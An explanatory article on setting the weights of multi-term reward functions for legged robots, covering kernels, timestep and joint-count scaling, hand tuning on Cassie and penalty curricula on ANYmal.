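# Setting the weights of many-term robot rewards: hand tuning, curricula and automated search

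## Reward terms, weights and what a tuning trial involves

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. In robotics the controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network. Many times a second, the policy receives inputs such as joint angles, body rotation and the speed an operator has commanded, and outputs a command, typically a target position for every joint. After each step, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total score. For walking robots, the formula is usually a sum of ten to thirty measured quantities, each multiplied by a weight. Someone has to choose these weights, which strongly affect whether the trained robot trots, shuffles or stands still.

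Learning of this kind takes a huge number of attempts, and real legged robots fall over. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to train the policy in a physics simulator and then copy it onto the real robot. Current simulators run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a single graphics processor (GPU). A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, simulated or real. The most popular learning algorithm for legged robots, PPO (proximal policy optimization), learns only from data that the current policy has just produced. A rival, SAC (soft actor-critic), also reuses older data. Both algorithms have their own settings, such as the learning rate, which are called hyperparameters and are separate from the reward weights.

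What the algorithm maximises is the discounted return, a sum over time in which later rewards count for less. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, train on the standard form, the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is 0.99. A reward 100 steps away then counts for 0.37 of an immediate one. Their robots act 50 times a second, so 100 steps is two seconds.

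### The weighted sum

The reward at each step is r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, where each reward term rᵢ is a measured quantity and wᵢ is its weight. Some researchers multiply the terms instead, but the sum is far more common. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) divides the sum into task terms, which score how well the robot follows its commanded velocity, and style terms, which discourage rough or wasteful motion. Most style terms are penalty terms, which subtract reward. Ha and colleagues found no general rules for deciding which terms to include.

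In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) use the eight reward terms below for three dog-sized, twelve-joint robots made by Unitree (the A1, Go1 and Go2). The third column gives illustrative round numbers for a robot trotting steadily.

| Term | Weight | Value in a steady trot | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal speed tracking, exp(−e²/0.25) | 1.5 | 0.96 (error 0.1 m/s) | +1.44 |
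| Turning-rate tracking, exp(−e²/0.25) | 0.75 | 0.96 (error 0.1 rad/s) | +0.72 |
| Vertical body speed, squared | −2.0 | 0.01 (0.1 m/s) | −0.02 |
| Roll and pitch rate, squared | −0.05 | 0.25 (0.5 rad/s) | −0.013 |
| Joint torque, squared and summed | −0.0002 | 1,200 (10 N m at each joint) | −0.24 |
| Joint acceleration, squared and summed | −0.00000025 | 120,000 (100 rad/s² at each joint) | −0.03 |
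| Action rate (change in the policy's output since the last step), squared and summed | −0.01 | 1.08 (0.3 at each joint) | −0.011 |
| Feet air time | 0.01 | 0.1 s | +0.001 |

The torque weight in the second column is 10,000 times smaller than the weight on vertical body speed, but the torque penalty is twelve times larger. The weights alone would wrongly suggest that vertical body speed matters most in the formula and torque hardly matters, because the terms have different units and very different typical sizes. Each weight both converts units and reflects how much the designer cares about the term, and you can't tell the two apart from the number alone.

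Torque can go much higher. The Go1's motors can produce up to 23.7 N m, or 35.55 N m at the knees, according to the simulation settings in *SafeExplorer* (2026). With every joint at its limit, the squared torques sum to about 9,550 and the penalty is 1.9, which is more than the maximum reward for speed tracking.

Even the last column doesn't quite measure importance, because learning depends on how much each term would change if the behaviour changed. Small changes in behaviour would leave most of the 1.44 for speed tracking intact. If the robot's speed error rose from 0.1 to 0.15 m/s, it would lose 0.07, which it could recover by cutting every torque by 16 per cent. This set of weights therefore fixes an exchange rate between accuracy and effort, and the rate shifts with the robot's current behaviour because both terms are nonlinear.

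Software can report each term's actual contribution, so users don't have to guess at typical values. The robot-learning framework *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) logs the episode total of every weighted term so that users can see which ones dominate. A tutorial from the chip designer Arm, *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark*, prints a similar log for the Unitree H1 humanoid at iteration 15 of 3,000. Speed tracking contributes +0.018, the action-rate penalty −0.013 and the penalty for falling −0.2. Falling accounts for more than two-thirds of the total penalty. That share should fall sharply over the next few hundred iterations, as the robot learns to stay up, even if the weights don't change.

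Some researchers use these contributions directly to tune the weights. *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot* (2023) describes adjusting the weights on the positive reward terms for a walking humanoid until each term had roughly the same average value per episode. With a lower weight on imitating a reference gait, the simulated robots quickly learned to earn the reward for following speed commands, but the imitation reward stopped rising and the gait was unnatural.

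The Arm log also has a negative total, which is a hazard because if every step's reward is negative, a policy can score higher by falling early and ending the episode. One defence is a large penalty for falling. Another is to floor each step's total at zero, as *SafeExplorer* does, but then all steps with negative totals score the same, however bad they are. Bohlinger and Peters floor most of their sum and also phase in the penalties during training, which is called a penalty curriculum.

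### Exponential kernels and tolerances

The two tracking terms in the table pass the error through an exponential kernel, exp(−e²/s), which turns any error into a reward between 0 and 1. Ha and colleagues explain that bounded terms make training more stable. A raw squared error, by contrast, can become very large when a simulated robot tumbles.

The number s is the tolerance. With s = 0.25 and the error in m/s, the kernel behaves like this:

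| Error (m/s) | Reward | Reward gained per m/s of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 0.35 | 0.61 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The right-hand column is the slope, which the learning algorithm uses to improve the robot's behaviour. It peaks at an error of about 0.35 m/s and falls almost to zero as the error grows. If a robot is standing still when its command is 1 m/s, speeding up by 0.1 m/s earns it about 0.03 after multiplying by the weight of 1.5. If that movement adds 0.05 to the torque penalty, the first step towards walking lowers the total reward.

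Small commands cause the opposite problem, because the same tolerance is looser relative to them. In *SafeExplorer*'s Go1 task, the simulator draws the forward and sideways commands uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s and scores tracking with the same tolerance of 0.25. A robot that never moved would collect, on average, 56 per cent of the full speed-tracking reward.

Near the target, the kernel is approximately 1 − e²/s, so a weighted kernel acts like a penalty on squared error with weight w/s. The tolerance therefore works as a second weight. For the Unitree robots above, w/s is 1.5/0.25, or 6. For a 270-gram quadruped, *Around the World* (2026) sets the forward-speed weight to 3.0 and the tolerance to 0.005. The weight is only twice as large, but w/s is 600, a hundred times as large. The smaller tolerance also makes the reward useful over a narrower range of errors. An error of 0.1 m/s already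 cuts the kernel to 0.14, and at 0.5 m/s it is effectively zero.

The tolerance is easy to get wrong because papers often call it sigma, but some divide by sigma and others by sigma squared. Sabatini and colleagues use sigma = 0.5 and square it, which gives the familiar 0.25. *UniLab* (2026) uses sigma = 0.25 and squares it, so its tolerance is 0.0625, and an error of 0.5 m/s earns 0.02 instead of the 0.37 it would earn with the Unitree table's settings. Anyone who copies "0.25" from one codebase to another may cut the tolerance to a quarter without noticing.

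Another version omits the square, exp(−|e|/s), and its slope is steepest at the target. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) uses it to make robots mimic reference motions, and lists a weight and a scale for every tracking term on each robot. On its quadruped, the weight for angular velocity is twice the weight for foot position (3.0 against 1.5), but the scales are 0.5 and 2.0, so the angular velocity term is eight times as steep near the target. Rewards for robot hands also need both numbers set. For tracking points on a grasped object, *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses a weight of 1.5 and a shaping constant of 0.02.

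Applying several kernels to the same error can give a reward both reach and precision. *QuadVerse* (2026) scores the gap between simulated and real joint positions with exp(−2.5e²), exp(−20e²) and exp(−100e²), each at a weight of 100. At an error of 0.5, the loosest kernel still returns 0.54 while the other two are close to zero, so the reward still has a useful gradient. Near the target, the strictest kernel supplies about four-fifths of the gradient. The drawback is that a single measured quantity needs three weights and three tolerances.

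### Timesteps and joint counts

A robot that acts 100 times a second collects twice as many rewards per second as one that acts 50 times. Most current software corrects for this by multiplying every weight by the length of a control step, dt. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) lists all nine weights for the quadruped ANYmal in this form, such as 1dt for speed tracking and 0.00002dt for torque. The Genesis simulator's documentation, *Training a locomotion policy with RL*, explains that weights can then be read as rates per second. At 50 steps a second, a weight of 1.5 adds at most 0.03 per step, or 30 over a 20-second run, and the total is the same at 100 steps a second.

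Zakka and colleagues say that scaling rewards by the time step keeps their magnitudes independent of the simulation frequency. This holds for terms that accumulate steadily, but others need some care. Sabatini and colleagues set the H1's fall penalty at −200. Because a fall happens once, the scaled penalty is −4 with a 0.02-second step but −2 with a 0.01-second step. The action-rate term compares neighbouring steps, and for the same smooth motion the differences shrink as the steps get shorter. The discount factor also applies per step, so at γ = 0.99 doubling the control frequency shortens the horizon from two seconds to one.

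Papers also differ in which timestep they multiply by. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) trains a Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back and scales its weights by the physics simulator's step of 0.005 seconds, although the policy acts every 0.02 seconds. This doesn't affect the ratios between the weights, but a published weight of 1.0 adds 0.005 per decision in this set-up and 0.02 in one that uses the control step.

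The problem also arises within a single control step, during which the simulator may compute the torque many times. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) averages squared torque over those inner steps so that the balance between reward terms stays the same when the control frequency changes.

Joint counts matter for similar reasons. A sum of squared torques is larger over 30 joints than over 12, even if the torque per joint is the same. Bohlinger and Peters train on 50 robots with between 6 and 34 joints, and they average joint terms over joints and foot terms over feet. Their torque weight is 0.0004, twice the Unitree figure, but it multiplies an average. On a twelve-joint robot, it equals a weight of about 0.00003 on the sum, so their torque penalty is about one sixth of the one in the table above.

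### Multiplying every weight by the same number

Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every policy's return by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In principle, only the ratios between weights matter, so an engineer can fix one weight and tune the others.

Scaling all the rewards by the same factor can still change learning. SAC maximises reward plus α times entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are, which keeps it exploring. With α fixed, making the rewards ten times larger has the same effect as making α ten times smaller, which weakens the incentive to explore and changes the optimal policy. Sabatini and colleagues let the algorithm adjust α automatically, which offsets much of this effect, but the adjustment starts from a preset value (0.001) and takes time.

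PPO is less sensitive to the overall scale of the reward, because common implementations rescale their estimates of how good each action was before they update the policy. This rescaling doesn't apply to PPO's second network, which predicts future return. Multiplying every reward weight by ten makes the values it must predict ten times as large and its squared errors a hundred times as large, so its updates reach the algorithm's size cap sooner. The overall scale can therefore make training slow or unstable, even though in theory it doesn't change which policy is best.

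### What a trial involves and what it costs

A tuning trial has four steps: set the weights, train a policy, watch its rollouts, and measure how well it does the job. When a program rather than a person proposes the weights, engineers call that process the outer loop. The inner loop trains a policy with those weights and returns a score.

That score has to be a task metric that stays fixed while the weights vary, because changing a weight changes the total reward even if the robot behaves the same way. In the worked example above, the eight terms add up to about 1.85 per step, and halving the torque weight raises the total to 1.97 with no change in how the robot moves. Bohlinger and Peters report the error in following speed commands alongside the return. Zhong and colleagues, who study robots with failing motors, ran 1,000 randomised trials and measured how often the robot stayed up and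 how much space its arm could reach. mjlab has a separate component for logging such metrics.

A single metric can mislead too. In the Arm log, the speed error of 0.12 looks respectable on its own, but every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground, after 61 steps on average. Some faults don't show up in any of the usual numbers, so a trial still includes watching the rollouts. Rudin and colleagues found that their policies always converged to a trot, but until they tuned the weights, the robot often dragged a leg or held its body oddly high or low. Sabatini and colleagues observed that high final rewards didn't always mean natural movement, notably on the G1 humanoid.

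The cost of a trial has fallen enormously. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work on rough-terrain walking that took 82 to 120 hours of training per policy. With 4,096 simulated robots on one workstation GPU, they trained ANYmal in under 4 minutes on flat ground and under 20 on rough ground. Researchers have since spent part of that gain on harder problems:

| Source | Training run |
|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | Rough ground: about 150 million steps, under 20 minutes |
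| Arm | H1 humanoid, rough ground: 3,000 iterations, about 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Bohlinger and Peters | One robot with randomised body: 1 billion steps |
| Zhong and colleagues | Go2 with arm: 80,000 iterations, nearly 8 billion steps |

One run per setting is also not really enough, since results vary with the random seed. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a suite of simulated robot tasks, reports its locomotion results over five seeds. Repeating each tuning trial over five seeds takes five times as much computation.

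Trying every combination of weights is impractical even when trials are short. Giving each of 15 weights a low, medium and high value produces 3¹⁵, or 14,348,907, combinations. One GPU would need about 546 years to test them at 20 minutes each, or 109 years at 4 minutes each, and a person who looked at each result for one minute would need 27 years of continuous work. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can be fixed, which divides these figures by three. But three values make a coarse grid for weights that span nearly seven orders of magnitude in the Unitree table, and the count leaves out the tolerances. Changing one weight at a time is feasible, since a baseline and two alternatives for each weight take 31 trials, or about ten hours at 20 minutes each. However, this misses every improvement that requires changing two weights together, and trade-offs like the one between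 torque and speed give good reason to expect some.

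## Tuning by hand: the bipedal robot Cassie

Since nobody can try every combination of weights, most engineers start from a guess, train a policy, watch it move, decide what is wrong, edit the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions that this loop is nicknamed "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks.

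Students learn to tune rewards in a similar way. In Stanford CS123's *Lab 4*, they train a small four-legged robot called Pupper, first with only the velocity-tracking terms, then with a penalty for effort added, and then with any terms they like. Each run takes between 20 minutes and two hours. The instructions tell students to leave the other settings alone while they tune the reward, and warn that small changes can have unexpected effects. Menlo's *Tutorial 6*, on the Asimov humanoid, recommends a similar order, starting with speed tracking and staying upright, then adding terms for how the feet move, and then terms for smoothness and safety.

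Two research teams described in unusual detail how they tuned reward weights by hand for Cassie, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics. Cassie stands about a metre tall, weighs 31 kg and has ten motors. It has small feet and carries most of its weight in the pelvis, so it falls far more easily than a quadruped.

### Redesigning the reward one defect at a time

In *Learning Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019), Xie, Dao and colleagues set out to describe the repeated redesign that they say researchers often leave undocumented. They began with a reference motion, a rough recording of how the joints should move through a stride. Their first reward had three terms, for matching the reference joint angles (weight 0.5), pelvis position (0.3) and pelvis orientation (0.2).

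A policy trained this way could step in place on the real robot, but the pelvis shook. The shaking didn't stop the simulated robot from doing its task, so a task metric could easily have missed it, but it would have worn out the hardware. The team wrote a new reward for this defect, and others for the defects they noticed later:

| Defect | What the new reward encouraged |
|---|---|
| Pelvis shakes | Low pelvis rotation speed ω, scored as exp(−ω²) |
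| Feet hit the ground hard enough to risk damaging the legs | Low vertical foot speeds, scored as exp(−v²) with both feet's squared speeds added |
| Movements are rougher than necessary | Low joint acceleration |
| Feet rise only 10 cm | Lifting each foot at least 20 cm |

In the general recipe, half of the new reward went to the fix and half to keeping the body where the command put it. The joint-tracking term was gone, so something else had to stop the policy from forgetting how to step. In an earlier version of the work, *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (Xie, Clary and colleagues, 2019), the team had no such safeguard. They continued training the stepping policy on the steady-pelvis reward with a commanded speed of zero, and Cassie learned to stand still, because a motionless pelvis earns the maximum reward.

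To fix this, Xie and colleagues recorded which actions the old policy took in several thousand situations, then pulled the new policy towards those actions while it learned from the new reward. Cassie then stepped in place with a much steadier pelvis. The more common approach is to add a term to the old reward and rebalance the weights. Xie and colleagues say this leads to increasingly cumbersome rewards and unexpected changes in behaviour. Their method still has weights to choose, including a weight of 10 on the pull towards the old policy, but the designer has only one new objective to balance in each round.

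Another Cassie project, *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits* (2020), argues that rewards shaped by trial and error work for only one gait. It replaces them with penalties on forces and velocities that switch on and off during the stride. Changing the timing produces walking, running, hopping or skipping from the same formula. The designer still makes choices, but a setting such as timing is easier to reason about than a torque weight.

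### Weights for walking, running and jumping

*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weighted sum and lists its weights for three skills. Cassie learns each skill in three stages. Stage 1 covers a single task, such as walking forward or jumping in place. Stage 2 varies the commands, and stage 3 also varies the simulated physics to prepare the policy for the real robot.

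Every term in their reward is an exponential kernel, exp(−α × error), so even the smoothing terms are positive. For example, the robot earns reward for low torque instead of losing reward for high torque. The weights are divided by their total, so each one is a share of the maximum reward. Li and colleagues list a nominal value for each weight, plus adjustments, and the figures below are the sums. An arrow marks a change from the stage 1 value to the value used in stages 2 and 3.

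| Term | Walking | Running | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor positions | 15 | 15 | 15 → 7.5 |
| Pelvis height | 5 | 5 | 5 → 3 |
| Foot height | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| *Motion tracking, total* | 23 | 30 | 30 → 20.5 |
| Pelvis position | 6 | 7.5 | 13 → 15 |
| Pelvis velocity | 15 | 15 | 0 → 12.5 |
| Pelvis orientation | 7.5 → 12.5 | 5 → 10 | 12.5 → 10 |
| Pelvis rotation rate | 3 | 3 → 7.5 | 3 → 10 |
| *Task completion, total* | 31.5 → 36.5 | 30.5 → 40 | 28.5 → 47.5 |
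| Foot impact | 3 → 10 | 10 | 5 → 10 |
| Torque | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Motor velocity | 0 | 0 → 3 | 0 |
| Joint acceleration | 3 | 3 | 3 → 0 |
| Change of action | 3 | 5 | 0 → 10 |
| *Smoothing, total* | 12 → 19 | 21 → 24 | 11 → 23 |

Li and colleagues give three principles for changing the weights between stages. Motion tracking should dominate in stage 1, so that the robot learns the skill by copying the reference. Task completion should dominate from stage 2. The smoothing weight should start low, because early penalties for rough movement may make the robot too cautious to learn, and should rise once the robot has learned the skill.

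The table only partly follows these principles, so anyone who set weights from the principles alone would get a different reward. In stage 1, motion tracking has the largest total for jumping, but only narrowly. It is level with task completion for running and clearly smaller for walking. Smoothing is supposed to be the smallest group throughout, but for jumping it ends up above motion tracking, and for running its share of the total stays at about 26 per cent. These sums don't show which group affects learning most, since each term also has its own α.

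The reference motions help explain the size of the adjustments. For walking, the team had 1,331 reference gaits covering different speeds and heights, so copying the reference achieves most of the task. Only two of the twelve weights change after stage 1. One is the orientation weight, and the reference gaits don't include turning. Running has a single reference, at about 3 m/s, and three weights change. Jumping has one animation of a jump on the spot, which is a poor guide to a long jump. Nine weights change, and the weight on matching the reference motor positions halves.

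Differences between the skills come mostly from the flight phase, when both feet are off the ground. Foot height has a weight of 10 for running and jumping but 3 for walking. The weight on changes of action is also higher, at 5 for running and 10 for jumping, to smooth their more aggressive movements.

The policies worked on the real Cassie without further tuning. The robot ran 400 metres in 2 minutes 34 seconds and jumped 1.4 metres forward. Li and colleagues call the tuning relatively streamlined, because only 24 of the 72 entries differ from the nominal values. But that count comes from the finished table, so it is a poor measure of how much work it took to find those 24 values.

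Weights alone weren't enough, either. Because every term is positive, Cassie could collect a good deal of reward by standing still. When the task is to jump on the spot, a motionless robot satisfies all the task terms, which make up 41 per cent of the maximum reward in stage 1. The team therefore ended an episode whenever the feet strayed too far from the reference height. Without this rule, the robot tended to stay mostly on the ground. The team relaxed the limit in later stages to let the robot move more freely.

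Policies often get stuck standing still. In *SHOES* (2026), a quadruped policy first learns to walk with the usual gait-shaping terms, then adapts in a second stage of training. Keeping the weights on those terms above zero in the second stage made the policy stand still or walk conservatively, so the team removed all of the terms. Li and colleagues advise the opposite, raising smoothing later in training. The difference may be that *SHOES* freezes the original network, which already contains the learned style, and trains an adaptation on top.

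### A worked example: shuffling feet

Suppose a robot trained with the eight-term Unitree reward from the previous section follows its speed commands but shuffles, barely lifting its feet. The engineer notices the shuffling in a rollout, then has to work out why it scores better than stepping.

The obvious candidate is the feet-air-time term, which LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* describes as a reward for long steps. Its weight is only 0.01. Suppose, for illustration, that proper steps would raise its value from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and increase the torque penalty by 5 per cent, from 0.24 to 0.252. Stepping properly would then add 0.002 to the reward and 0.012 to the penalty, so the robot would score higher by shuffling.

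Changing either weight could fix this. Cutting the torque weight to less than a sixth of its current value would work, but it would also reduce the penalty for wasted effort in every other movement. Raising the air-time weight is more targeted. The break-even point is 0.06, so the engineer might try 0.1, change nothing else and retrain.

A much higher air-time weight could lead the robot to take long steps at the wrong speed. Menlo's *Reward Design* lists a weight of 0.5 for Asimov, also to discourage shuffling. In the Unitree reward, that weight would make the longer steps worth an extra 0.1, or 0.088 after the penalty for the added torque. If a larger speed error made long steps easier, the robot could let the error grow from 0.1 to 0.16 m/s and still earn more total reward.

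After retraining, the engineer checks that the feet rise, that speed tracking hasn't worsened and that no new defect has appeared. If the robot still shuffles, the weight may not be the cause. Menlo reports that reward changes alone didn't get Asimov walking on hardware; the team also had to model the motors, timing and sensor inputs more accurately.

Sometimes the reward is missing a term. osrbot's *Design Notes*, from a small walking-robot project, describes a robot that went round in circles while appearing to move forward, because the reward measured speed relative to the body. The project fixed this by penalising turning and increasing the penalty for sideways movement. When the same robot limped and lifted its legs weakly, the project raised two weights, added a penalty for asymmetric knees and enlarged the reference gait in one revision. Making several changes at once can save time,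 but nobody can tell afterwards which one helped.

### Reward curves and separate value estimates

Videos show what the robot does, and per-term reward curves help explain why. For the shuffling robot, the speed-tracking reward would rise during training while the air-time reward stayed flat. The curves should show each term before weighting, so that runs with different weights can be compared.

Since a term's contribution doesn't show how strongly it shapes behaviour, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a more direct measure. Many learning algorithms, including SAC, train a network to predict the future return Q of taking an action in a given situation. Because the reward is a weighted sum, Q is one too:

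Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ

The network can therefore predict each Qᵢ separately, and the algorithm adds them up to improve the policy as usual. A simple version did worse than ordinary SAC, but after two changes to the training method, it did as well or slightly better overall on eight simulated tasks.

With separate predictions, MacGlashan and colleagues can calculate each term's influence, which is how much the direction of the next policy update would change if that term were removed. It equals the term's weight multiplied by how steeply Qᵢ changes with the action. A term that gives the same reward for every action has no influence, however much it contributes to the total.

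One team trained a simulated two-legged walker to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted forward reward was close to zero. The walker had learned that moving was risky before it learned that moving forward brought reward. The team then started the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the walker made significantly more forward progress early on.

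Separate predictions for each reward term can also show that a problem doesn't come from the weights. In a simulated moon-landing task, the prediction for the landing reward went flat just after touchdown because the simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and the policy's inputs didn't change during the wait. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving improved the prediction. An engineer looking only at total reward might have spent days adjusting the landing weight.

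The method's predictions describe the current policy, so an engineer can't use them to work out how the robot will behave after retraining with new weights. Computing influence also requires a Q-function, and PPO, the usual choice for legged robots and the one Xie and colleagues used, normally predicts only the value of a situation, not of each possible action. Most people tuning a walking robot therefore have only reward curves and videos to work from.

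### Strengths and weaknesses of hand tuning

Hand tuning needs few runs. Xie and colleagues' published design tree contains seven reference-tracking policies and ten refinements, although it may leave out failed attempts. An early learned controller for the quadruped ANYmal took about two days to tune. An experienced engineer can avoid trying most of the possible weight settings because the robot's behavior in a rollout suggests what to change.

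People also notice faults that nobody thought to measure. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine policies for a simulated humanoid scored at least 75 per cent on the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The study had only two raters, but some of the policies made the humanoid flail wildly, so few people would probably disagree.

Watching videos is less reliable for subtler faults. Across the study's tasks, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot completed the task, but only 0.54 for whether it did so naturally. Forces are especially hard to see. One simulated care robot scored well on scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A walking robot's hard foot impacts could go unnoticed in the same way, so it helps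 to log contact forces as well.

The order of changes matters too. In the shuffling example, proper steps earn 0.02 with an air-time weight of 0.1 and lose 0.012 to the torque penalty. If the engineer later doubles the torque weight to save energy, the penalty rises to 0.024, more than the steps earn, and the shuffle comes back. If the engineer had doubled the torque weight first, raising the air-time weight to 0.1 would have looked useless, and the engineer might have dropped the idea. Changing one weight at a time makes each result easier to interpret, but it hides interactions like this one.

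Much of what the engineer learns is also lost. A published table lists the weights that worked, but usually not the ones that failed, the order of the changes or the defect each weight was meant to fix. Someone moving the reward to a new robot can't tell whether a foot-impact weight of 10 was carefully chosen or never adjusted. Better logs would help, and language-model agents that run the same tuning loop, as in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), can number and record every experiment.

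## Raising penalty weights during training: the quadruped ANYmal

Engineers who tune by hand often add the penalties last, once the robot can move. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) built that order into a single training run in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. They trained ANYmal, a 32 kg quadruped with twelve motors, and multiplied all the penalty weights by one number that rose during training.

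They did this because low fixed penalties on joint torque and joint speed produced unnatural motion, while high ones made the robot stand still.

### Why standing still is a local optimum

A learning algorithm improves a policy through small changes, so the policy can settle at a local optimum, a behaviour that scores better than similar behaviours but worse than some very different one.

The table below gives an example for a robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s. The tracking reward uses Hwangbo and colleagues' formula for linear velocity, 10/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ), where x is four times the speed error. The penalties are invented, and show only how much more the robot is penalized for moving than for standing. They rise steeply at first because a robot that hasn't learned to step will slip and jerk.

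| Speed (m/s) | Tracking reward | Full penalty | Total with full penalty | Total with 30% of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.20 | −0.15 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 1.97 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 1.52 |
| 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.70 | 0.80 | 1.99 |

With the full penalty, walking at 1 m/s gives the highest reward, but starting to move slowly gives a lower reward than standing still. The robot mostly makes small movements at this stage, so it learns to move less. With 30 per cent of the penalty, every increase in speed raises the reward.

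Restoring the full penalty later doesn't have to undo this progress, because a robot that already walks at 1 m/s would lose reward by slowing down towards a standstill.

### The curriculum factor

Hwangbo and colleagues call their multiplier the curriculum factor, k. It starts at 0.3, and after every training iteration they update it with

k_next = k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger, but never larger than 1. The factor reaches about 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000.

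For walking, k multiplies six of the eight terms. All eight coefficients are rates per second.

| Term | Listed coefficient | At the start | After 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Angular velocity tracking | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Joint torque, squared | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.0047 |
| Joint speed, squared | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Foot clearance | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.094 |
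| Foot slip | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.88 |
| Body tilt | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Change in torque, squared | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The penalties change in size relative to the task reward, but the ratios between them stay fixed. This makes the schedule much simpler than the one for Cassie, where Li and colleagues changed individual weights between stages. The factor that scales the penalties also scales the random disturbances that the simulator applies to the robot.

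The starting value of k must be low enough that the robot starts moving, which an engineer can check by watching the first hundred iterations. In the example above, the first slow steps no longer increase the total reward once k passes 0.34, after about 40 iterations, so a robot that hasn't started moving by then may never do so. The exponent should bring k to roughly 0.9 or higher by the end of training. With an exponent of 0.997 that takes about 810 iterations, so the engineer needs to know roughly how long training will last.

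Hwangbo and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.997 for all their tasks, including getting up after a fall. They suspected that many other rising schedules would work about as well. But they didn't report a comparison of schedules or a run with k fixed at 1, so we can't tell from their results how much the schedule contributed.

### Tuning effort and results on the robot

Training with the schedule still required tuning. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that designing and tuning the costs and starting positions for walking takes about two days for someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning. One run took four hours on a desktop computer, so at most a dozen full runs fit into two days in sequence. They saved some work by fixing the cost of a fall at 1 and tuning everything else around it.

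Developing the fall-recovery behavior took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks, but the team had to revise the cost function several times to make it do so safely, because hard impacts, fast leg swings and collisions with fragile parts are difficult to express as costs. Each run took eleven hours, and the person doing the work had never used a real robot.

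All of this tuning took place in simulation, and the policies then worked on the real ANYmal. Over 30 seconds of random commands, the walking policy had an average speed error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller. It also used about 30 per cent less torque and 20 per cent less mechanical power. A separate policy ran at 1.5 m/s, beating the robot's record of 1.2 m/s. The recovery policy got the robot up from all nine starting positions after the team relaxed the limits on joint speed.

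These results depended heavily on how the motors were simulated. ANYmal's motors drive the joints through springs, which makes their response hard to predict. The team recorded less than four minutes of data from the real motors and trained a small neural network on it to predict their torque. On data from the walking and running policies, the network's average error was 0.97 N m, compared with 5.74 N m for a model of an ideal motor that responds instantly.

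The team also trained one policy with the idealised motor and another with a hand-built motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. The training procedure was otherwise identical, but neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling, and the robot's limbs shook violently. The fault was in the simulator, though someone who saw only the hardware might have blamed the smoothness weight.

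### Schedules driven by time, terrain or performance

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem with a light, open-source quadruped, which learned to stand still because this kept several penalties low. They multiplied the penalties by a factor that rises linearly from 0 to 1. Starting at zero means that no penalty discourages the robot's first steps, but the robot can also learn a wild gait that it has to unlearn later.

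They gave the random noise in the simulator its own factor, which rises more slowly, and found that this worked better than a shared factor. Hwangbo and colleagues had used a single factor for both penalties and disturbances. Separate factors let the robot refine its gait before the simulation gets much harder, but they add another schedule to set.

A schedule based on time raises the penalties even if the robot is learning slowly. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by tying some penalties to a difficulty level. Its policy makes a newer ANYmal place its feet on a sequence of target points. The level goes up if the robot completes at least ten stages of the sequence in an episode and goes down if it completes fewer than five.

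The scale on penalties for wrong or broken contacts starts at zero and rises by 0.25 with each level. The terrain also gets harder with the level, and a penalty on fast foot movements switches on beyond a certain level. A robot that struggles therefore gets both easier ground and lower penalties, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. The project's ablations (runs that leave out one component) don't test the penalty schedule.

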